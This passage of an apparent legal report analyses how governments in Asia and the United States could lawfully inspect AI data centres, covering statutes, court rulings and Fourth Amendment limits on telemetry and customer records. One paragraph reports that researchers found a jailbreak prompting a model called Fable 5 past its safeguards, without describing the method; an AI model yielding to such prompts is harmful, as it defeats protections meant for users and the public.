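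The imagined compute statute does fairly well on this test because it checks compliance with a licence and its only sanction is a fine. Its weak point is scope, since "relevant records" is not limited in the way the tax law was. A drafter would also have to set penalties carefully. A fine of several million dollars a day would help an American agency, but it might lead a Japanese court to find that the operator had no real choice, and the third reason would then count against the agency.

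A Japanese agency would need a new statute to inspect AI data centres. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and lets the government look into harmful uses, but it sets no penalties and gives officials no power to enter a data centre.

### South Korea

South Korea can already inspect AI companies under Article 40 of its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT may demand documents or open an investigation when it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a complaint about one. Its officials may enter the company's offices and places of business and examine books, documents and other objects. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct a breach.

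One of those duties requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce safety risks and report the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in the imagined licence. If the data centre were in Seoul, the ministry could investigate the developer based on the power readings, provided someone passed them on. The Act applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, which probably excludes an operator that only rents out machines. To inspect the rented machine hall, the ministry would have to argue that it is one of the developer's places of business.

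South Korea's penalties are mild. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but there is no listed fine for refusing to let inspectors in. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, until late January 2027 or later. During that period, it does not intend to impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The legal power to inspect has therefore had little chance to produce disputes.

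When disputes arise, the procedure will mostly come from South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, a general law from 2007. Officials must keep an investigation to the minimum its purpose requires and may not use it for other purposes. They normally give seven days' written notice, unless the notice would let someone destroy evidence. The agency's 24 hours' notice would be too short for an ordinary visit.

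The Korean Constitution requires a judge's warrant for searches and seizures, but the Supreme Court applies this mainly to criminal investigations. In 2013 the court held that customs officers needed no warrant to open an international parcel and test a sample of its contents, because this was an ordinary border check, even though the sample turned out to be methamphetamine. In 2016 it held that officers did need a warrant, either beforehand or soon afterwards, when they opened a particular shipment and took drugs from it as part of a criminal inquiry. By the same reasoning, a compute inspector would not need a warrant to count chips, but would need one if they came with prosecutors to collect evidence against the developer.

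A company may be able to sue before the visit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that taxpayers can challenge a decision to open a tax investigation without waiting for a tax bill, because the decision is an administrative act. The same reasoning should apply to a decision under Article 40, though no court appears to have tested this. The company could also ask the court to suspend the investigation in the meantime.

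### China

China's police have had an explicit power to inspect data centres since November 2018, when the Ministry of Public Security's rules on internet security inspections took effect. The rules cover companies that provide internet access, data centres, domain names and online information services. Police may enter business premises and machine rooms, question managers, and read and copy information connected with the inspection. They can also test a company's systems remotely for weaknesses, after announcing the time and scope of the test.

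In China, police do not involve a judge in on-site inspections. At least two officers must attend and show their police identification and a written notice from a public security office at county level or above. They must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential and may use what they learn only to protect network security. These requirements limit how the police behave, but the office that signs the notice is part of the same force that carries out the inspection. In late 2025 the ministry published a draft to replace the 2018 rules, so these requirements may change.

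At a data centre, the police check among other things whether the operator has recorded which customers rent its machines. The operator's customer list and usage logs would thus be within reach, but the rules are about network security and do not mention the amount of computing that anyone does. Later laws add to them without quite filling that gap:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and amended from January 2026, requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months and punishes those who obstruct an inspection.
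- The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges companies to hand over data that the police or state security agencies need for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the approval is internal.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, lets regulators visit premises and inspect equipment. With written approval from the head of their department, they may seal or seize machines that they can show someone used to process personal data illegally.
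- The 2023 measures on generative AI make providers explain the source, size and type of their training data, and how their algorithms work, when inspectors ask. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so a developer could argue that they do not reach a model it has not released.

An inspector in the example could combine several of these and see much of what the compute agency wants. The Chinese government could probably begin monitoring training runs directly by issuing a new regulation.

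Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for breaching the constitution, so China has no equivalent of *Hunter* or *Canara Bank*. An operator can still sue over particular official acts under the Administrative Litigation Law. A court can annul a fine or a seizure if the officials lacked evidence, exceeded their powers, broke the required procedure or acted in an obviously unreasonable way. The officials have to prove that they acted lawfully.

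The inspection itself is harder to challenge. The Supreme People's Court has told lower courts not to hear cases about preparatory steps, or about acts with no real effect on a company's rights, and a judge could treat an ordinary visit as either. An operator would therefore have grounds to sue if the police had sealed its machines, but might not if they had only copied its logs. Criminal investigation measures are also excluded. A company that sues over a fine may ask the court to examine some lower-level policy documents behind it, but not ministry rules like those of 2018. Filing a suit does not normally suspend the official act. A company that depends on the same authorities for its permits might also choose not to sue, even if it has a good case.

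### The five countries compared

The table covers inspections to check compliance with a licence. In Canada, Japan and South Korea, the answer on whether officials need a warrant changes if they are gathering evidence for a prosecution.

| Country | Need for a warrant | Safeguards required | Court review available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | None for a regulated trade, though some statutes require one if the owner refuses entry | A reasonable statute and relevant demands; strong protection for lawyers' files | Courts can strike down the statute or set aside a demand; the *Binance* appeal may change the test |
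| India | None on the cases so far | Specified officials, a reasonable factual basis and proportionate means | High Courts and the Supreme Court can strike down the statute |
| Japan | None if the compulsion is indirect and the purpose is not criminal | Defined scope, moderate penalties and a strong public need | Constitutional defence if prosecuted for refusing |
| South Korea | None | Minimum necessary scope; usually seven days' written notice | Probably a suit against the decision to investigate, with a possible suspension |
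| China | None | Two officers, identification, a written police notice and confidentiality | Suits over fines and seizures; doubtful for the visit itself, and none against the ministry's rules |

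## Whether the agency was given the power it claims

Before arguing about warrants or privacy, an operator can question whether the legislature gave the agency the power it is using. American judges usually decide that question first, because they avoid constitutional rulings when a statute settles the case. The caterer in *Colonnade* won on this kind of argument, because Congress had not authorised agents to break locks.

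The statute in the example lets inspectors enter a licensed facility and examine "relevant records". Counting chips and reading logs fit those words well enough. But tapping cables for sixty days is neither entering a building nor examining a record, and a trained model is a record only if the term is read broadly. The operator might therefore defeat both demands by arguing that the statute does not authorise them, without raising the Fourth Amendment.

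An agency with no statute of its own would be much worse off. Congress could probably pass one under its power over interstate commerce. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel and an instrument of interstate commerce, though none has ruled on data centres directly, according to a summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report by Legis1, a site that covers Congress. But Congress has not yet used that power to license computing, so people who want oversight sooner have looked for authority in existing statutes.

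### Powers already on the books

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) made the fullest search for existing powers, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They concluded that the government could not track and license chips, training and the release of models without new legislation, though they thought several existing laws would allow part of this. The table shows what officials could obtain under the three main candidates, and under an environmental law that people have proposed using on a related industry.

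| Statute | Reports | Records | Physical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to administer or enforce the Act |
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes | Yes, from people subject to export controls | Partly: controlled goods, and checks before a licence or after shipment |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes, on foreign-linked property and dealings | Yes, with the same limit | No express power |
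| Clean Air Act, section 114 | Yes, on emissions | Yes | Yes, to check emissions |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the President steer private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and expressly covers inspection of a company's premises and property. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers of very powerful models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's AI policy in January 2025, according to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so no court ruled on the reporting duty.

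Critics had said that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product and section 705 does not require an emergency. They were more troubled that the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. Even the surveys had drawn objections. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that using the section this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

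A compute agency would depart further from past practice by sending inspectors than by sending questionnaires. It would also have to tie each visit to a programme under the Defense Production Act, because section 705 of the Act is not a general power to investigate. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so the agency would need to show that a later extension covered its inspections.

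Another part of the Act lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities". In theory, officials could use it to steer scarce chips to companies that met licence conditions. Bullock and colleagues call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that no president has invoked since the Cold War.

Export control law gives the Commerce Department strong investigative powers over goods and technology that leave the country. The department can demand books and records, search controlled goods, and check what happened to a shipment after it arrived. These powers help with chips in a foreign data centre, but much less with 45,000 chips that an American operator bought and installed in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips and training a model on them is not an export.

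The President can use the emergency powers law, usually called IEEPA, only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The President may then "investigate" and "regulate" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An agency could use the law to demand the developer's records if the developer had a foreign investor, perhaps even a small one, but it would have trouble using the law against the hospital group.

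The purpose of an inspection power affects what inspectors may examine. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets environmental inspectors enter a site with a source of air pollution, and many data centres have diesel generators. But the right to test a generator's exhaust does not extend to the chips it powers. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Offutt, Zhu and Lawson, 2026) mentions section 114 of the Act as a possible basis for making cryptocurrency miners disclose information. It also describes a Senate bill that would expressly let federal agencies collect data on how much electricity data centres use. If Congress needs a new provision to collect electricity data, a compute agency could hardly use section 114 to obtain much more.

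The government could also write inspection rights into its contracts with AI companies. Bullock and colleagues consider conditions on federal funding reasonably likely to be used. Such contracts would let inspectors into data centres without new legislation, but only those whose owners want government money.

### How courts read broad words

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old statutes. That case also involved placing government monitors on private premises. A federal fisheries law let the government require fishing boats to carry observers but did not say whether it could make the boats' owners pay for them. The fisheries agency decided that owners of herring boats had to pay. Lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading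 of an ambiguous statute.

The justices overruled *Chevron* and sent the question of who had to pay the observers back to the lower courts. A judge must now decide what a statute means, and may treat the agency's view as informed advice but not as binding. A compute agency can therefore no longer win an argument over "relevant records" by showing that its reading is possible. The Fifth Circuit had already applied similar scrutiny to the charter-boat tracking rule, which it struck down partly because the same fisheries law did not authorise it.

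Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still choose to leave decisions to an agency. A statute could tell the agency to set the training threshold by regulation, and a court would then review only whether the agency had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly.

Under the major questions doctrine, judges require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. A system of permits for frontier AI training would very probably count as a major question, but a request for one company's power readings probably would not.

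In February 2026 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", but six justices held that these did not include a power to tax. The Act lists nine things a president may do, from investigating to prohibiting, and imposing tariffs is not among them. Congress had always used explicit terms when it delegated tariff powers in other statutes.

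Only three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. Roberts added that courts should be sceptical when a president cites an emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The part about emergencies did not win a majority, so it does not bind lower courts.

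A president who used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to inspect data centres would have a better textual argument than the one that failed for tariffs, because the statute lists "investigate" among the president's powers. But it limits that power to foreign-linked property and does not mention entering buildings. The textual reasoning that excluded tariffs would also weigh against interpreting IEEPA to let the president license every large data centre in the country.

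### Executive Order 14409 and the order to Anthropic

The executive branch disclaimed any such licensing in June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary system for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

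Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may read into section 3 and does not promise that the government will never license AI. The order does not mention data centres. An operator could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, but could cite it as evidence that the government did not think it was running a licensing system. In any case, a president cannot create a power over private companies just by signing an order. The Supreme Court established that in *Youngstown* (1952), after President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War.

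On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

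Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Such letters normally concern named customers who may be involved in weapons work, and Commerce has often used them for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users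 in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country.

The legal dispute was about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the legal framework "facially plausible". A model's weights are clearly technology, but users never receive them. Some of its answers might also be technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon. Rozenshtein noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

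The Harvard Law Review essay was more doubtful. Commerce had classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government was likely to answer that a rival could copy a model by distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the first model's answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the risk of copying should matter more for a model. On the published arguments, the challengers had the better case against a ban on all foreign access, and Commerce would have had a fair case for controlling the weights alone.

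The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators and whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the complaint relied on a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond both the export control law and IEEPA. IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion said the model counted as such material. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considered its most consequential argument.

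No judge ruled on any of this. On 26 June Commerce let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. Legion then dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Commerce could therefore try the same legal theory again, perhaps against a data centre operator that rents chips to foreign developers.

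A compute agency that cited national security could not be sure whether judges would accept the claim. They have divided over it in another dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin struck the label down and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a related case, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Anthropic has asked the panel to reconsider.

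### An agency that answers to the president

Some proposals would give AI oversight to a body insulated from politics. Congress has had much less power to create one since *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President may fire, without giving a reason, members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected them.

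The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes issuing binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing them in court. A compute monitoring agency would presumably do all of these, so the President could remove its commissioners at will.

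The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding its governors' protection against removal because of the bank's distinct history. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which five of nine justices let an injunction protecting Governor Lisa Cook stand while her case continued. A new agency for data centres would have no comparable history.

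This weakens part of Rasser's proposal for an AI security agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. A fixed term can still set when an appointment ends, but it probably cannot stop the President from ending it sooner. Several commentators suspected that the June order was retaliation for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and a president who can dismiss the head of an inspectorate can press it to inspect a company he dislikes. Published rules for choosing sites would now have to provide some of the protection that job security once gave.

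Congress can still impose procedural requirements on an agency, such as Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a vote large enough to need support from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may slow an agency down or stop it from acting. For compute inspections, requiring a vote would make sense for the annual inspection plan and emergency orders, but not for each visit.

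*Slaughter* also makes it riskier to rely on the agency's own judges for prior review. The majority in *Patel* had suggested that an administrative law judge could hear an owner's objection to a subpoena. *Slaughter* may affect those judges' job protections too, although the Court did not decide that. An operator could question the neutrality of a judge whom the President can fire. Review by a federal judge with life tenure would avoid this problem.

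### Whether existing powers are enough in an emergency

People who defend the existing statutes can point out that a dangerous training run may finish before Congress acts. If the agency in the example learned that the developer's run would finish in four days, it could not wait for a bill. The Defense Production Act is broadly worded, and official guidance allows the government to use the Act's priority and allocation powers against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that, under the major questions doctrine, a system of prior approval requires new legislation, but even they accept that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

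The June dispute gives this view some practical support. Anthropic complied within hours, and the order ended before any judge considered it. An emergency measure can achieve its purpose even if a court would eventually have struck it down.

That is a reason to expect officials to use these powers, but it does not show that the powers are lawful. The legal case for them is strongest when the government makes a single demand for information from one company over a few days. It weakens as the measure becomes longer and more general, and routine inspections of every licensed facility bear little resemblance to an emergency measure. Past emergencies also suggest that agencies use such powers with restraint. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used the Defense Production Act in its traditional way, to speed up the production of masks and ventilators.

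Improvised orders cause other problems. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, notes that the government presented its evidence against Fable 5 verbally and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what ended it. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using the model when it went offline. An operator reading about the episode would learn that the government can act, but not how to avoid a similar order.

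### What an authorising statute must say

Limits on scope, hours and the choice of sites help an inspection law survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. To settle that the agency has the power in the first place, Congress should also write the following into the statute:

1. A licence requirement in plain words. It should cover data centres above a stated computing capacity, and say whether the agency may change that figure by regulation.
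2. Each investigative power, listed separately: demanding reports, copying logs, entering buildings, examining chips, attaching measuring devices, and inspecting customers' code or models. Judges who noticed that tariffs were missing from a list of nine verbs would notice a missing power to install a cable tap.
3. The purpose of inspections, and whether inspectors may pass what they find to export control officials or prosecutors.
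4. The officials who may order a visit, with a duty to record their reasons. These should be federal officials, because Congress cannot order state governments to carry out a federal programme.
5. What happens if an operator refuses, including whether inspectors may ever use force and who must approve it.
6. An emergency power with a defined trigger and a short life. Rasser suggests a 72-hour review, then a temporary order that lapses unless officials issue a written decision within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is a looser version.
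7. Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before any shutdown, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. Maldonado would also make officials show that the dangerous capability is not already available in models they cannot control.
8. The court that hears objections, and how quickly it must decide.
9. Protection for trade secrets and customers' data, with penalties for inspectors who disclose them.

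A detailed list can quickly go out of date in this field. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI, and an agency that had to return to Congress for every new kind of sensor would be slower still. Congress could expressly let the agency approve new measuring devices of a defined type, such as those that record power use or data volumes but cannot read the data. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether a new device fit the definition.

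## Whether remote monitoring and access to customers' data are searches

Using a sensor may breach the Fourth Amendment even if Congress clearly authorises it. In the closest cases on continuous monitoring, fishing boat owners have challenged devices that keep reporting their boats' positions to the government.

### Trackers on fishing boats

In 2020 federal fisheries officials ordered the owners of charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to fit a GPS unit that reported the boat's position at least once an hour, year-round. The requirement covered family outings as well as paid fishing trips, with limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water. The unit cost about $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, and a typical owner netted about $26,000 a year. The Fifth Circuit set the rule aside in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, in an opinion by Judge Elrod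 (2023).

The government did not dispute that the fisheries law does not mention GPS reporting. It relied on a power to require "equipment" that helps enforce the law, and on a general power to take "necessary and appropriate" measures. The court rejected both arguments. Owners already had to declare each trip before leaving and report their catch before unloading it, so the tracker mostly gave officials information they already had. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not give one example of an inaccurate report. The court weighed both the loss of privacy and the expense against the benefits of tracking, and found almost no benefit. It also faulted the officials for treating public comments that cited the Fourth Amendment as if they were about the confidentiality of business data.

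The court expressly left open whether the rule violated the Fourth Amendment. Elrod wrote that the tracking appeared to be a search, that charter fishing was not closely regulated, and that the court had "serious concerns" about the rule, but one of the three judges did not join that discussion.

Maine collects far more data from its lobster boats. A 2023 state rule requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that records the boat's position once a minute while it is moving, even on personal trips. A boat that moved for ten hours would report about 600 positions, while a Gulf charter boat might have reported ten. The rate drops to once every six hours at a dock or mooring, according to the state's lawyers, Frey, Wright and Dafoe, in *Brief in Opposition*. They add that the regulators needed the one-minute rate to tell fishing from travelling and to estimate how many traps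 were on each line. Officials wanted the data to help protect right whales from fishing lines, measure lobster stocks and plan offshore energy projects.

Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, challenged the rule, but the First Circuit upheld it in *Thompson v. Wilson* in November 2025. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search. The lobstermen conceded that their trade was closely regulated and that Maine had a substantial interest in conserving the fishery. Both sides called the tracking an administrative search. On appeal, Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about close regulation, but the court held him to it. These concessions left only two of the *Burger* conditions in dispute, necessity and an adequate substitute for a warrant.

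He argued that the necessity condition was not met because Maine could manage with fewer reports, or with tracking only in federal waters. The court answered that the condition concerns whether the government needs to search without a warrant, not whether officials chose the least intrusive method. Their method need only reasonably serve their purpose. Tracking with less frequent reports would still be a warrantless search, and a tracker that owners could switch on and off might distort the data.

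The court also found an adequate substitute for a warrant, because the device tracks every boat in the same way and no inspector decides whom to search. Judge Thompson acknowledged that a search lasting as long as a boat is in the water tests the time limits courts expect under *Burger*, but thought the search was narrow enough because the device recorded only the boat's position. The Seventh Circuit had upheld electronic logging devices in commercial trucks in 2016.

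These two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Fifth Circuit decided its case on the statute and the agency's reasoning, while the First Circuit began from a concession that the charter captains in the Fifth Circuit case never made. Frank Thompson, the lobsterman in the First Circuit case, then asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Maine urged the justices to refuse, which would leave the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. Frey and colleagues pointed out that Thompson's petition relied on a trespass argument he had not made in the First Circuit.

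### Chip telemetry and cameras

Suppose the compute agency required each of the 45,000 chips in the example to report its power use and activity. Hourly reports would produce about 1.1 million readings a day, and reports every minute would produce about 65 million. The operator would cite the Gulf case and ask what these readings add to the power figures the agency already receives.

The agency would have a better answer than the fisheries officials did. The power figures made it suspect a training run, but could not show whether one took place or crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Readings from individual chips might show both. The agency should explain this when it makes the rule, and give a technical reason for the interval it chooses, as Maine's regulators did. If hourly readings can distinguish training from serving users, the Fifth Circuit would probably ask why the agency needs readings every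 minute, though the First Circuit would be less likely to.

The Maine ruling helps the agency only if data centres are closely regulated. Operators would dispute that, and under present law the agency would probably fail to prove it. If it failed, telemetry would need prior review. This should cause little difficulty, because installing sensors takes time and involves no surprise. The operator could put its objections to a judge before the sensors were switched on, and the judge could limit the monitoring to six months unless the agency justified a renewal.

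An operator's privacy claim is weaker than a boat owner's, because Elrod was worried about people's movements and a rack of chips stays in one place. But the operator also has a property argument. Police in *United States v. Jones* (2012) had attached a GPS device to a car, and the Supreme Court treated the physical intrusion as a search in itself. An agency that clamps a sensor onto the operator's cables intrudes in much the same way. The agency could avoid that argument by having the operator send readings from meters already in the building.

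Courts may also disagree about when the search happens. In the Maine case both sides treated the tracker's collection of data as the search, but the Seventh Circuit apparently focused on the later moment when an official examines a truck's records. A statute could allow for either view by requiring the sensors to store detailed readings on site under seal, and letting inspectors open them only with a warrant or after a published trigger, such as several weeks at full load.

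Cameras carry more legal risk because they record whatever is in front of them, including employees' faces, visitors and screens. The lobstermen had alleged that Maine's device could pick up sound on board, but the district court dismissed the allegation because the record showed that the device collected only time and position. An agency with cameras in a machine hall could not show that they collected so little. It could limit what they record by pointing them only at the rack doors, leaving out microphones and keeping the resolution too low to read a screen.

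Such a camera would show whether anyone had removed chips, but not what the chips were computing. A sealed door and an occasional count of the chips might detect removal nearly as well, and a court that weighs the loss of privacy would probably ask why the agency had not chosen those methods instead.

### Records in someone else's hands

The operator's customers did not sign the licence, and their rights depend largely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned a bank depositor's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the numbers a man had dialled on his home telephone. The Court reasoned that each customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information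 on. If courts applied the doctrine strictly to a data centre, customers could lose protection for everything they stored there.

The court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It did not apply the doctrine because the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and because Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them automatically and people can hardly do without one.

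On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended that reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019 a robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google gave them those three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The records came from Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

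The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both points. She reasoned that a search is a search however little officials learn, and in *Katz* (1967), the court's leading wiretap case, police had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. The two-hour limit was also less of a restraint than it seemed, since police could pick any two hours from data on hundreds of millions of people. As for choice, Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Kagan thought people do not give up their privacy just by using a phone in the ordinary way.

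The most useful passage for data centres is Kagan's comparison of location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. A customer could quote this to argue that its files on rented machines are protected. But the case decided only that obtaining location records is a search, and its reasoning is about individuals and their phones. A company that rents 30,000 chips has made a much more deliberate choice to use someone else's equipment than a phone user has.

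The justices also sent the question of whether the search was lawful back to the appeals court, which must decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each step. The case involved a criminal investigation, where police normally need a full warrant. If a customer proved that reading its files was a search, a compute agency could still argue that it needed only an administrative warrant.

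Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's property. Google's terms referred to them as "your" information and let him edit or delete them, and Google promised to keep out unauthorised people. Gorsuch also cited laws in Virginia, Texas and Georgia that treat computer data as property, and noted that a tenant has Fourth Amendment rights in a house that someone else owns. The developer in the example could use this argument more easily than Chatrie did, because it created its model and pays the operator for the machines that hold it. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

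Justice Alito, dissenting, asked where the line now lies. Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments can reveal as much as a phone's location, yet the majority did not say that police need a warrant for them. He predicted that the ruling would not stay limited to location data. He meant this as a criticism, but customers' lawyers will probably cite it in support of their case. The title of the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* already describes the ruling as covering more than location data. If courts read it that way, *Chatrie* will also matter for other records.

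### Usage records and encrypted files

The fullest application of these cases to compute, Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), predates *Chatrie*. It examines a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking, and to supply the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. Lu thinks the law probably allows the government to collect those details. But a company cannot tell from the number of chips a customer rents whether the model will be any good at hacking, and it might have to look at the customer's data to find out.

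Lu therefore separates usage metrics from content. Records of how much compute a customer buys, when it runs jobs and how it pays are like the dialled numbers in *Smith*, because the provider keeps them for its own business. Several appeals courts already treat internet addresses this way. Training data and other stored files are like the words spoken in a call, so the customer keeps its rights in them.

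*Chatrie* strengthens the protection for content but barely changes the rule on metrics. The agency could probably obtain eighteen months of detailed logs without infringing the developer's Fourth Amendment rights. The developer could argue that such logs are as revealing as a phone's location, but they describe a company's use of machines, and the justices were concerned about visits to doctors, churches and private homes.

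The operator could still insist on prior review, because the logs are its own business records and the hotel owners won that right in *Patel*. Customers must therefore rely on the operator to object for them. An operator worried about its licence may not want to object, so a statute should let customers do so in their own name.

The same distinction applies to the agency's plan to tap the developer's cables for sixty days. A device that counts how much data passes between chips is like one that records dialled numbers, while a device that reads the data is like a wiretap. After *Chatrie*, the agency could not avoid the problem by reading only a two-minute sample.

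Lu argues that encryption strengthens a customer's claim. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the provider cannot read the files it holds. The companies also offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the provider even while chips process it. Lu compares these measures to locking a briefcase, which courts accept as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy.

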